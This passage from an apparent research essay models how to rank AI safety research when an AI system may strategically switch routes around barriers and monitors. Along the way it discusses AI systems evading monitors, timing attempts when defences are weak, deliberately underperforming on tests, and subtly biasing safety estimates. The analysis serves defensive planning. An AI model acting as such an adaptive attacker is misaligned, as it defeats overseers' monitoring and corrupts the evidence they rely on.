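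In the three-route example, suppose an analyst discovers that barrier A has always failed 2 percent of the time, not 20 percent as everyone thought. The record of past attempts is still a fair guide to which routes the system takes, because the system made those attempts against the barrier as it really was. If developers instead lower the failure rate from 20 to 2 percent, the record reflects behaviour under a defence that no longer exists. A network that treats both cases as new information about barrier A will make the same mistake as a fixed-probability ranking in the second case.

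Jackson and colleagues also suggest varying the probabilities of the root nodes, those without parents, to see which affect the risk most. They hope that such networks can show which defence reduces the risk most, but this depends on how the arrows are drawn. The attacker's choice of route can respond to a change in a barrier if arrows run from the barriers to that choice, but it stays the same if the choice is a root node.

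In their September 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network can't directly represent a feedback loop. The reason lies in how the network calculates the probability of a complete set of values:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | its parents) × P(x₂ | its parents) × … × P(xₙ | its parents)

To use this formula, one starts at the root nodes and follows the arrows. If attacks and defences depend on each other, neither can be calculated first. The usual solution is to give each period its own nodes, so that spring's defences influence summer's attacks, which influence autumn's defences.

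This limitation matters less for many decisions about priorities, because they can be modelled without a loop. A developer choosing which barrier to strengthen needs to know how the system will respond to the new defences, and arrows from the defences to the system's choice are enough to represent that. The developer has to divide the model into time periods only if it also wants to plan for its own later reactions, or for a system that waits.

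### What it costs to model change

According to the workshop report, most current risk models are snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed set of defences. Its suggestions for making them more dynamic include separate nodes for different times, rules for how defenders respond, and explicit feedback between attack and defence. All of these are technically feasible, but they add many parameters and much uncertainty. The participants were already worried about the number of links between parameters. With n parameters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so 10 parameters make 45 pairs. If the analyst gives each parameter a separate value for every quarter of a year, there are 40 parameters and 780 pairs.

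Estimating every parameter again for each possible defence would also take a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues say that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. In the ransomware scenario, an expert who repeated the 50 estimates for each of four defences would make 200 estimates per round.

Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based modelling, which simulates the actions of many attackers and defenders, as another approach. An option that takes less work is to keep the risk model static and revise it often. In the three-route example, that would work fairly well if developers could observe the attempts. They would strengthen barrier A, notice the system moving to route B, and strengthen barrier B next. But each revision comes after the system has moved, and the risk stays at 0.12 until the revision is made. Frequent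 revision might be acceptable for fraud or ransomware, where defenders see many attacks and can recover from most of them, but it is a poor plan for a harm that must not happen even once. The participants also doubted that the people who build and maintain risk models have the resources to keep up.

A more hopeful suggestion in the workshop report is to build several risk models with different assumptions and compare them. Two models might disagree about the total damage but agree on which of three interventions is best. The report treats such agreement as a good sign, which it is if the models differ on whether the attacker can respond to the intervention. In the earlier example with medicines for two biological agents, ten teams might put the chance that terrorists would choose agent Y anywhere from 55 to 90 percent. Using an event tree, all ten would rank the medicine for Y first. If the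 terrorists always chose the deadlier option, all ten would be wrong, since that medicine would save nobody. At least one of the models compared should therefore let the attacker respond.

Analysts have even less to work from when the AI system itself is the attacker. According to the workshop report, loss of control has no historical precedents to help them list scenarios and no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to loss of control, but there is no AI-free case in which to measure a baseline risk.

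### Barriers that fail together

A risk analyst might reply that none of this is new, because engineers have long had methods for failures that depend on one another. One of the simplest is the beta-factor model for common-cause failure, such as two pumps losing the same power supply. It splits each barrier's failure probability, q, into a share β that comes from a cause common to all the barriers and a share 1 − β that comes from causes of its own. For two barriers,

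P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

Suppose two monitoring systems each miss an attack with probability 0.05, and a tenth of the misses come from a blind spot they share, perhaps because developers trained both on the same examples. Then β is 0.1 and the probability that both miss is

0.005 + 0.045² = 0.007

If the failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be 0.05², or 0.0025. A fairly small overlap therefore makes a joint failure almost three times as likely, and about 70 percent of joint failures come from the shared blind spot.

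The overlap also changes which improvement reduces the risk most. If the two monitors were independent, halving the failure probability of either would halve the risk. With the shared blind spot, halving only the first monitor's own failures reduces the risk by 14 percent. Halving β while keeping each monitor's total failure rate at 0.05 reduces it by 32 percent. Making the monitors less alike can therefore reduce the risk more than improving one of them, even if neither becomes more reliable individually.

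This kind of dependence is why Dung and Mai advised researchers to favour techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes to see how far the techniques fail for the same reasons, and found overlaps. The calculation with two monitors supports their advice, as long as a system must get past the techniques one after another.

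The advice can be wrong for barriers on separate routes. The table compares barriers that fail independently with barriers whose failures overlap as much as possible, so that whenever a stronger barrier fails, every weaker one fails too.

| Arrangement of barriers | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if failures overlap fully |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers on one route, each failing at 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
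| Three routes (0.20, 0.12, 0.05), system knows only the odds | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same three routes, system can find out which barriers would fail | 0.33 | 0.20 |

When barriers are layered, overlapping failures help the attacker, because one weakness opens every layer. If the system can instead look for an open route, overlap helps the defender, because barriers that fail together leave at least one route open less often. If the system knows only the odds and makes a single attempt, it takes route A, and whether the other barriers would have failed at the same time doesn't matter.

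### Why correlation is not adaptation

The middle row of the table shows the limit of methods for dependent failures. An analyst could measure every correlation between the three barriers perfectly and still predict, using the original route weights, that upgrading barrier A would cut the risk by 67 percent, when the reduction against a best responder is 40 percent.

A correlation is a feature of one fixed joint distribution, the list of all possible combinations of events with a probability for each. It says how often barriers fail together under the present defences. When a system adapts, that distribution depends on which defences the developer chooses. Let d stand for the set of defences, wᵣ for the probability that the system takes route r, and sᵣ(d) for its chance of getting past all the barriers on that route. The standard calculation is

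R(d) = w₁s₁(d) + w₂s₂(d) + …

With a strategic system it becomes

R(d) = w₁(d)s₁(d) + w₂(d)s₂(d) + …

Correlations between the layers of a route affect s, while adaptation affects w, so a better estimate of s can't correct a mistake in w. The same formula covers a system that chooses when to act, if the analyst counts an attempt on a day when the barriers are weak as a different route from an attempt on an ordinary day. If the weights add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the system makes no attempt.

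Modelling correlation is enough whenever the weights w stay the same. They stay the same for honest errors, such as two monitors overlooking the same kind of bug, because nobody chooses where the errors occur. They also stay the same if there is only one route and the system is certain to try it, even if the system is strategic. An analyst who wants to know only the present risk doesn't need a response model either, provided the weights come from good evidence about behaviour under the present defences. An upgrade to the defences may also leave w unchanged for a while if the system cannot detect it.

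Some dependencies contain both elements. Murray and colleagues discuss the danger that tests underestimate what an AI model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. They call this a common cause that could make every risk estimate too low at once, and expect its probability to matter more than any other parameter in a network that included it. The beta-factor approach works well for insufficient effort by testers but not for deliberate underperformance, because the probability that a model underperforms deliberately may change with the tests, as the evaluation game showed.

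### Adding the system's choice as a node

An analyst can include adaptation in a Bayesian network by adding a node for the route the system takes, with "no attempt" as one of its values. Arrows run into this node from the defences and from a second new node for the system's aims. The outcome then depends on the route and the barriers along it. The rest of the network, including any common causes, can stay the same.

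The table for the new node can need more probabilities than any panel of experts could estimate. The smuggling example, with three ports and two levels of screening, needed 24. With ten routes, each with a weak or strong barrier, the table needs 10,240 (ten for each of 1,024 possible sets of defences), even if the system's aims are known.

A response model calculates the 10,240 numbers instead. Quantal response requires the barriers' failure probabilities, which are already in the network, plus values for λ and for how much the system would lose by being caught. If it isn't clear what the system wants or believes, adversarial risk analysis can supply a distribution over its aims and beliefs. This adds far fewer parameters than the workshop participants feared, but only because the analyst assumes a rule for how the system chooses. If that rule is wrong, all the calculated numbers are wrong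 too, so the analyst should check whether the priorities change under a different rule.

An analyst can also use the network to infer which rule fits. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the system in the three-route example follows quantal response with λ = 10 or takes routes A, B and C with fixed probabilities of 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. Until a barrier changes, both rules give the same probabilities. After developers upgrade barrier A, the quantal rule gives route B a probability of 0.54, while the fixed rule still gives 0.27. One attempt by route B would then raise the probability of the quantal rule from one half to two thirds, while an attempt by route A would lower it to one quarter.

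To estimate how a system responds to defences, an analyst therefore has to record which defences were in place at each attempt and what the system could have known about them. Developers can't wait for real attempts at catastrophic harm, so the data would have to come from harmless substitutes, such as the experiment with forbidden shortcuts. A system that recognises the experiment might respond differently when the stakes are real.

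## How should alignment research be ranked if the system may adapt?

Even without data on how a system responds, we can often tell whether a fixed-probability ranking overrates or underrates a piece of research. This depends mainly on what the research changes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups research into risk assessment, development, control of deployed systems, and resilience, which means preparing society for incidents that still occur. These categories cover the field sensibly, but they don't help much with ranking research when the system may adapt. Control would include both a monitor that guards one route and a plan for shutting down a system caught misbehaving, yet a fixed-probability ranking may overvalue the monitor and assigns no value to the shutdown plan.

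### What the research changes

The table sorts research by its point of action instead.

| What the research changes | Example | Value in a fixed-probability ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One route | A better barrier against data theft | Too high if the system can switch routes, too low if the upgrade deters it |
| All routes at once | A monitor that detects harmful plans of any kind | About right, but too low relative to work on one route if the system switches |
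| Whether the system has a harmful aim | Training methods | Right if the risk model includes the aim, otherwise zero |
| What the system knows about the defences | Hiding when monitors are weak | Zero, which is wrong if the system uses what it learns |
| The cost of being caught | Reliable shutdown or retraining | Zero, which is wrong if the system weighs that cost |
| The size of the harm | Backups and isolated networks | About right, unless the system wants the harm itself |
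| Which routes the analyst knows about | Searching for new attacks | Zero, which is most wrong under best response |

In the three-route example, displacement undid part of the benefit of upgrading barrier A. Research that improves every barrier by the same proportion avoids this problem. If it multiplies each success probability by k, then

w₁ks₁ + w₂ks₂ + … = k(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)

max(ks₁, ks₂, …) = k × max(s₁, s₂, …)

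Halving all three failure probabilities halves the risk under both response models. The routes keep their order, so the system has no reason to switch.

Research that stops a harmful aim from forming also causes no displacement, since a system without the aim makes no attempts that could move elsewhere. But this research would get no credit in the assessor's original table, which was built on the assumption that the system makes an attempt. Its results are also hard to measure. Dung and Mai judge that early deceptive alignment could undermine five of the seven techniques they compare. The exceptions are AI debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. If training halves only the attempts that testers can see, its true value is lower than its measured value under any ranking method.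 Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, so their comparison can't be used to rank training methods against them.

Research that limits what the system knows can reduce risk without improving any barrier. In the example, a system that can check in advance which barriers would hold succeeds with probability 0.33. If developers stop it from checking, it knows only the odds that each barrier will hold, and its probability of success falls by 40 percent, to 0.20.

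However, secrecy can also work against deterrence. Suppose developers strengthen barrier A so that route A succeeds only 2 percent of the time. If the system doesn't notice, it keeps using route A. If it notices and there is no penalty for failure, it switches to route B, which succeeds 12 percent of the time, so developers should hide the upgrade. If it notices and the penalty for being caught is 0.15, it makes no attempt, so developers should announce the upgrade.

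Raising the penalty for being caught deters a system only past a threshold. With the current barriers, a best responder gives up on route A when the penalty exceeds 0.25, because its expected payoff at that point is 0.20 × 1 − 0.80 × 0.25 = 0. Raising the penalty from 0.15 to 0.24 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.26 stops every attempt. A fixed-probability ranking gives both changes a value of zero, which is correct for honest errors or for a system that doesn't care what happens to it after it fails.

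The value of research that limits damage depends on whether the system aims to cause damage. Suppose developers halve the harm that results when the system succeeds by route A. If the system aims only to succeed, it stays on route A, and expected harm falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If it aims to do as much harm as possible, it switches to route B, and expected harm falls only to 0.12.

### Comparing three projects

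Suppose developers can afford one of three research projects, which cost the same and are certain to work. Project 1 cuts barrier A's failure probability to 0.02. Project 2 halves all three failure probabilities. Project 3 makes training less likely to produce a system with a harmful aim, which halves the number of strategic attempts.

Let p be the share of attempts that come from a strategic system, and suppose for now that the system is a best responder. The other attempts follow the assessor's fixed weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The present risk is then 0.161 + 0.039p, and a project's gain is the amount by which it lowers that risk.

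Project 1 lowers the risk from non-strategic attempts by 0.6 × 0.18, or 0.108, and the risk from strategic attempts by 0.20 − 0.12, or 0.08. The same method gives the gains from the other two:

Project 1: 0.108(1 − p) + 0.08p = 0.108 − 0.028p

Project 2: 0.0805(1 − p) + 0.10p = 0.0805 + 0.0195p

Project 3: 0.5 × 0.20p = 0.10p

Project 1 is best when few attempts are strategic. Project 2 overtakes it when p reaches 0.0275/0.0475, or about 58 percent. Project 3 overtakes project 1 at about 84 percent, but it never overtakes project 2 and ties with it only when every attempt is strategic.

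The order changes if the system loses 0.15 when caught. Projects 1 and 2 both bring every route below the deterrence threshold of about 0.13, so each stops all the strategic attempts. They differ only on the non-strategic attempts, which project 1 handles better, so project 1 ranks first whenever p is below 1.

With a slightly smaller penalty of 0.13, route B is still worth trying after project 1, but project 2 makes every route too risky, so the system attempts none. Project 2 then ranks first once p exceeds about 19 percent.

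These numbers illustrate the reasoning and don't rank real research programmes. Real projects differ in cost and may fail. Work that would improve every barrier at once is often more speculative than work on a known weakness. If there is no penalty, every attempt is strategic and project 1 is certain to work, project 2 needs at least an 80 percent chance of success to match project 1.

### When blocking one route reveals another

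All these results assume that the analyst has listed every route, but an argument from alignment theory casts doubt on whether anyone can. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes what may happen when programmers try to remove bad behaviour by penalising each instance they foresee.

The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points from its score for any outcome in which it does so. It then considers cocaine, and when they penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, it plans to invent a new one. After further penalties, it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising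 campaign to persuade people to take it. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to harmless tasks. Later, when it has become too capable for them to edit, it considers altering people's brains to produce opiates.

Let U₁ be the AI's original scoring rule and X₁ the option that scores highest. The programmers add a penalty P₁ that covers X₁, which gives a new rule:

U₂ = U₁ + P₁

The new best option, X₂, will probably be very similar to X₁, because whatever made X₁ score highly under U₁ also applies to options like it. The AI needs only the smallest change that avoids the penalty. Each increase in capability adds new options, so the programmers need another penalty.

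Arbital gives three conditions for this to keep happening. The AI must be choosing actions for their consequences, or searching in some other way that can find a similar option when the first is blocked. The set of possible actions must be too complicated for anyone to describe all the relevant similar options. And the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because one can check every square. Chess is complicated but fails the third, because its programmers can define winning exactly and so don't need an endless list of forbidden moves.

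The argument is about penalties that change what an AI wants, but the same reasoning applies to barriers that change what it can achieve, if the system is searching for ways to succeed and many of them are similar. Suppose an unlisted route similar to route A has a success probability of 0.19, perhaps the same data theft using a different program. Against a best responder that faces no penalty, the gain from project 1 then falls from 0.08 to 0.01.

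If project 2 also halves the neighbour's success probability, it overtakes project 1 at a p of about 23 percent, down from 58 percent. If project 2 improves only the three listed barriers, it also gains only 0.01 against the strategic system. Project 3 is then the best of the three once p exceeds about 55 percent, because it doesn't depend on knowing the routes.

Discovering the neighbouring route gains nothing by itself. But if developers can then block it as effectively as they block route A, the discovery raises project 1's gain against a best responder from 0.01 back to 0.08. A fixed-probability ranking would miss this because an unlisted route has no basic event in the model.

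The article concludes that developers should confine an AI to a list of approved strategies instead of adding to a list of forbidden ones. In the classification above, this approach acts on all routes at once, including those nobody has thought of, but it would also rule out many harmless and useful actions. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what is given up to make a system safe, such as performance. They point out that a higher safety tax gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid it.

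Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the article. He agreed with most of the reasoning but saw it as a case against one kind of design, an AI that maximises an explicitly defined goal. He thought such designs would fail for many other reasons, and that reasonable people would not try to fix them by adding penalties. The reply was that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options.

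Christiano was right that developers would use other designs. Nobody trains current language models by writing down a definition of happiness and a list of exceptions. But the first condition requires only that an agent keep searching after it is blocked, and it can do this even if nobody gave it an explicit goal to maximise.

### A procedure for ranking research

The procedure starts with a list of routes to harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others for searching for hazards systematically, without starting from familiar scenarios. Analysts review a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace possible causes forward from the system and backward from the harm.

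Lists of strategic behaviour are also useful. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) includes a category for models that subtly corrupt safety research, for instance by introducing small biases into a data analysis. Such corruption could affect the ranking itself. Suppose an AI system helps to estimate the failure probabilities and reports 0.02 for barrier A instead of 0.20. Route B then appears to contribute most of the risk, so developers work on barrier B, but this does not reduce the risk from a best responder that is using route A.

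The analyst next calculates each project's gain under several response models. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe warn in *Stop the Compartmentalization* that security-game methods that handle only one kind of uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs or rationality, can fail when a defender faces several kinds. The table therefore varies both the penalty and how accurately the system chooses. Imperfect choice means quantal response with λ = 10.

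| Response model for strategic attempts | Gain from project 1 if p is 1 | Gain from project 2 if p is 1 | Gain from project 3 if p is 1 | Project 2 overtakes project 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, no penalty | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 58% |
| Imperfect choice, no penalty | 0.077 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 72% |
| Imperfect choice, penalty 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.063 | 76% |
| Best response, penalty 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | never |
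| Best response, penalty 0.13 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 19% |

If p is 0, the gains are 0.108, 0.0805 and 0 in every row.

The last column shows where the order of projects 1 and 2 flips. The analyst then looks for comparisons that hold in every row. Project 2 is at least as good as project 3 in every row, at every value of p. Project 1 is better than project 3 in every row as long as p is below 84 percent. If the list of routes is complete, the analyst can report both results without knowing how the system responds. The unlisted neighbour of route A would overturn both results if project 2 did not cover it.

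The order of projects 1 and 2 doesn't hold when the system can adapt, so the analyst needs another way to choose between them. One option is to pick the project with the lowest worst-case risk. That risk is 0.12 for project 1, 0.10 for project 2 and 0.161 for project 3, so this rule selects project 2. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) proposes minimax regret, a less conservative rule for defenders who don't know an attacker's payoffs.

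A project's regret in a given case is the gain from the best project in that case minus the project's own gain. The rule selects the project whose largest regret is smallest. Here each gain is linear in p, so the largest regret always occurs when p is 0 or 1, and the analyst needs to check only those two values.

In the first four rows of the table, project 1's largest regret is 0.02, which occurs if every attempt comes from a best responder with no penalty. Project 2's is 0.0275, which occurs if no attempts are strategic, and project 3's is 0.108, so the rule selects project 1. Adding the last row raises project 1's largest regret to 0.12, because in that case project 2 deters the system and project 1 doesn't. The rule then selects project 2.

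The analyst can use regret to decide what to investigate next. The penalty must be between about 0.11 and 0.136 for project 2 to deter a best responder when project 1 would not. If developers could rule out that range, the regret rule would favour project 1, even if they knew nothing about p. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues likewise use regret to decide what a defender should find out about the attacker's payoffs.

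A well-known weakness of regret is that the choice between two projects can depend on a third. Suppose project 3 cut strategic attempts by 60 percent instead of 50. In the first row, its gain at a p of 1 would rise to 0.12. Using the first four rows again, project 1's largest regret would rise to 0.04 while project 2's stayed at 0.0275, so the rule would now select project 2 even though neither of those projects had changed. An analyst should publish the gains and flip points along with the final choice, so that readers can see how much depends on the rule.

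### Does worst-case ranking neglect most research?

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes, because good average performance can hide rare but severe failures. Applied literally, a worst-case ranking credits only work on the weakest route. But in the three-route example, developers need barrier B as soon as barrier A is strong.

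Rankings should compare sets of projects and account for when each project will finish. Suppose that upgrading barrier A takes one year and upgrading barrier B takes two. If both teams start now, the risk is 0.20 in the first year, 0.12 in the second and 0.05 after that. If work on B starts only after A is finished, the risk stays at 0.12 for an extra year. Starting on B now therefore lowers the risk in the third year by 0.07, even though finishing B today would not reduce the current risk.

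Ranking sets of projects can also select a project that never ranks first by itself. With no penalty and funding for two of the three projects, projects 1 and 2 are the best pair until p reaches about 84 percent. Above that, projects 2 and 3 are better, because project 3 halves the number of strategic attempts and project 2 halves their chance of success.

A funder can divide credit between separate teams by averaging each team's contribution over every order in which they might finish. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Upgrading barriers A and B to 0.02 gains 0.15 in total. If A comes first, it contributes 0.08 and B contributes 0.07. If B comes first, it contributes nothing and A contributes 0.15. The averages are 0.115 for A and 0.035 for B. This is a reasonable way to reward finished work, but it doesn't determine which project to start next.

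### What if nobody knows which route is weakest?

Estimates of failure probabilities for AI safeguards are likely to be poor, and few outsiders check the research behind them. Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person can't give a precise rate, but they suggest that such checks are uncommon.

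Developers who don't know which route is weakest have a reason to favour work on all routes. Suppose they know that the three failure probabilities are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05, but not which barrier has which. If they pick one barrier at random and cut its failure probability to 0.02, they have a one in three chance of choosing the weakest. The expected gain against a best responder is 0.08/3, or about 0.027. Cutting all three failure probabilities by 14 percent would gain 0.028.

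This comparison assumes that the system knows more than the developers. If it is just as ignorant, assuming a best response is too pessimistic, and the analyst should give more weight to imperfect choice. Project 2 would then need a larger share of strategic attempts to overtake project 1, as the table's rows for imperfect choice show.

### What if present systems find few routes?

So far there is little direct evidence that AI models switch to another way of causing harm when one is blocked. If a system knows only one way, blocking that may be enough, and preparing for it to switch could waste money.

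Suppose a system always makes an attempt but at first knows only route A. Project 1 lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.02, a gain of 0.18, while project 2 gains 0.10. When the system discovers route B, project 1's gain falls to 0.08 and project 2's stays the same. Let f be the share of the system's time in use that passes before the discovery. Project 1's average gain is

0.18f + 0.08(1 − f) = 0.08 + 0.10f

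This exceeds 0.10 when f is above 0.2, so developers who expect to replace a system before it has explored much should block the route it knows. The objection is correct for such systems, even strategic ones.

A count of the routes that present systems find is a much weaker basis for ranking research that takes years and is meant for more capable successors. Arbital's story depends on new options appearing as the AI improves, so developers can infer little from that count about what later systems will find. A ranking should use the range of routes expected when the research is ready.

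### What if nobody can estimate the share of strategic attempts?

Nobody has a good estimate of p, and it may differ between AI models and kinds of harm. But when there is no penalty for being caught, developers only need to know whether p is above or below 58 percent to choose between projects 1 and 2. At a p of 50 or 65 percent, the wrong choice is worse by less than 0.004, so a precise estimate near 58 percent would help little.

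Finding out p before choosing a project can be more valuable if p is likely to be near one end of its range. Suppose developers think it equally likely that all attempts are strategic or that none are. Choosing project 1 now gives an average gain of 0.094. Finding out first, then choosing the better project, gives an average of (0.108 + 0.10)/2, or 0.104. An experiment that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 0.01, about 5.5 percent of the present risk.

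In homeland security, Shan and Zhuang asked whether it is worse for a defender to mistake a strategic attacker for a non-strategic one or the reverse. They divided a budget of $675 million among 47 US urban areas, using estimates of expected property losses from terrorism. For one plan, they assumed that the attacker would see the defences and choose the best target. For the other, they assumed that the probabilities of attack were fixed. They varied how well protection worked and how many cities a non-strategic attacker might hit.

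In every case they tried with this budget, the plan for a strategic attacker did at least as well as the other plan unless the chance of a non-strategic attacker was above 73 percent. When they varied the budget, the lowest threshold was above 58 percent, though they note that it could fall below 50 percent in extreme cases. They conclude that, when in doubt, assuming a strategic attacker is safer. Their model leaves out secrecy and deterrence and assumes that both sides value the targets equally.

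Their conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to research projects. In the comparison with no penalty, the loss is 0.0275 from choosing project 2 when no attempts are strategic, but only 0.02 from choosing project 1 when all of them are. Wrongly assuming that the system is strategic is the slightly worse mistake here, because route B is much harder than route A and the system loses a lot by switching.

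If barrier B failed with probability 0.18 instead of 0.12, project 1 would gain only 0.02 against a best responder. Wrongly choosing project 1 would then lose 0.08, compared with 0.0185 for wrongly choosing project 2. The flip point would fall from 58 percent to about 19 percent. Developers who can't estimate p should therefore start by finding out how close the second-weakest route is to the weakest.
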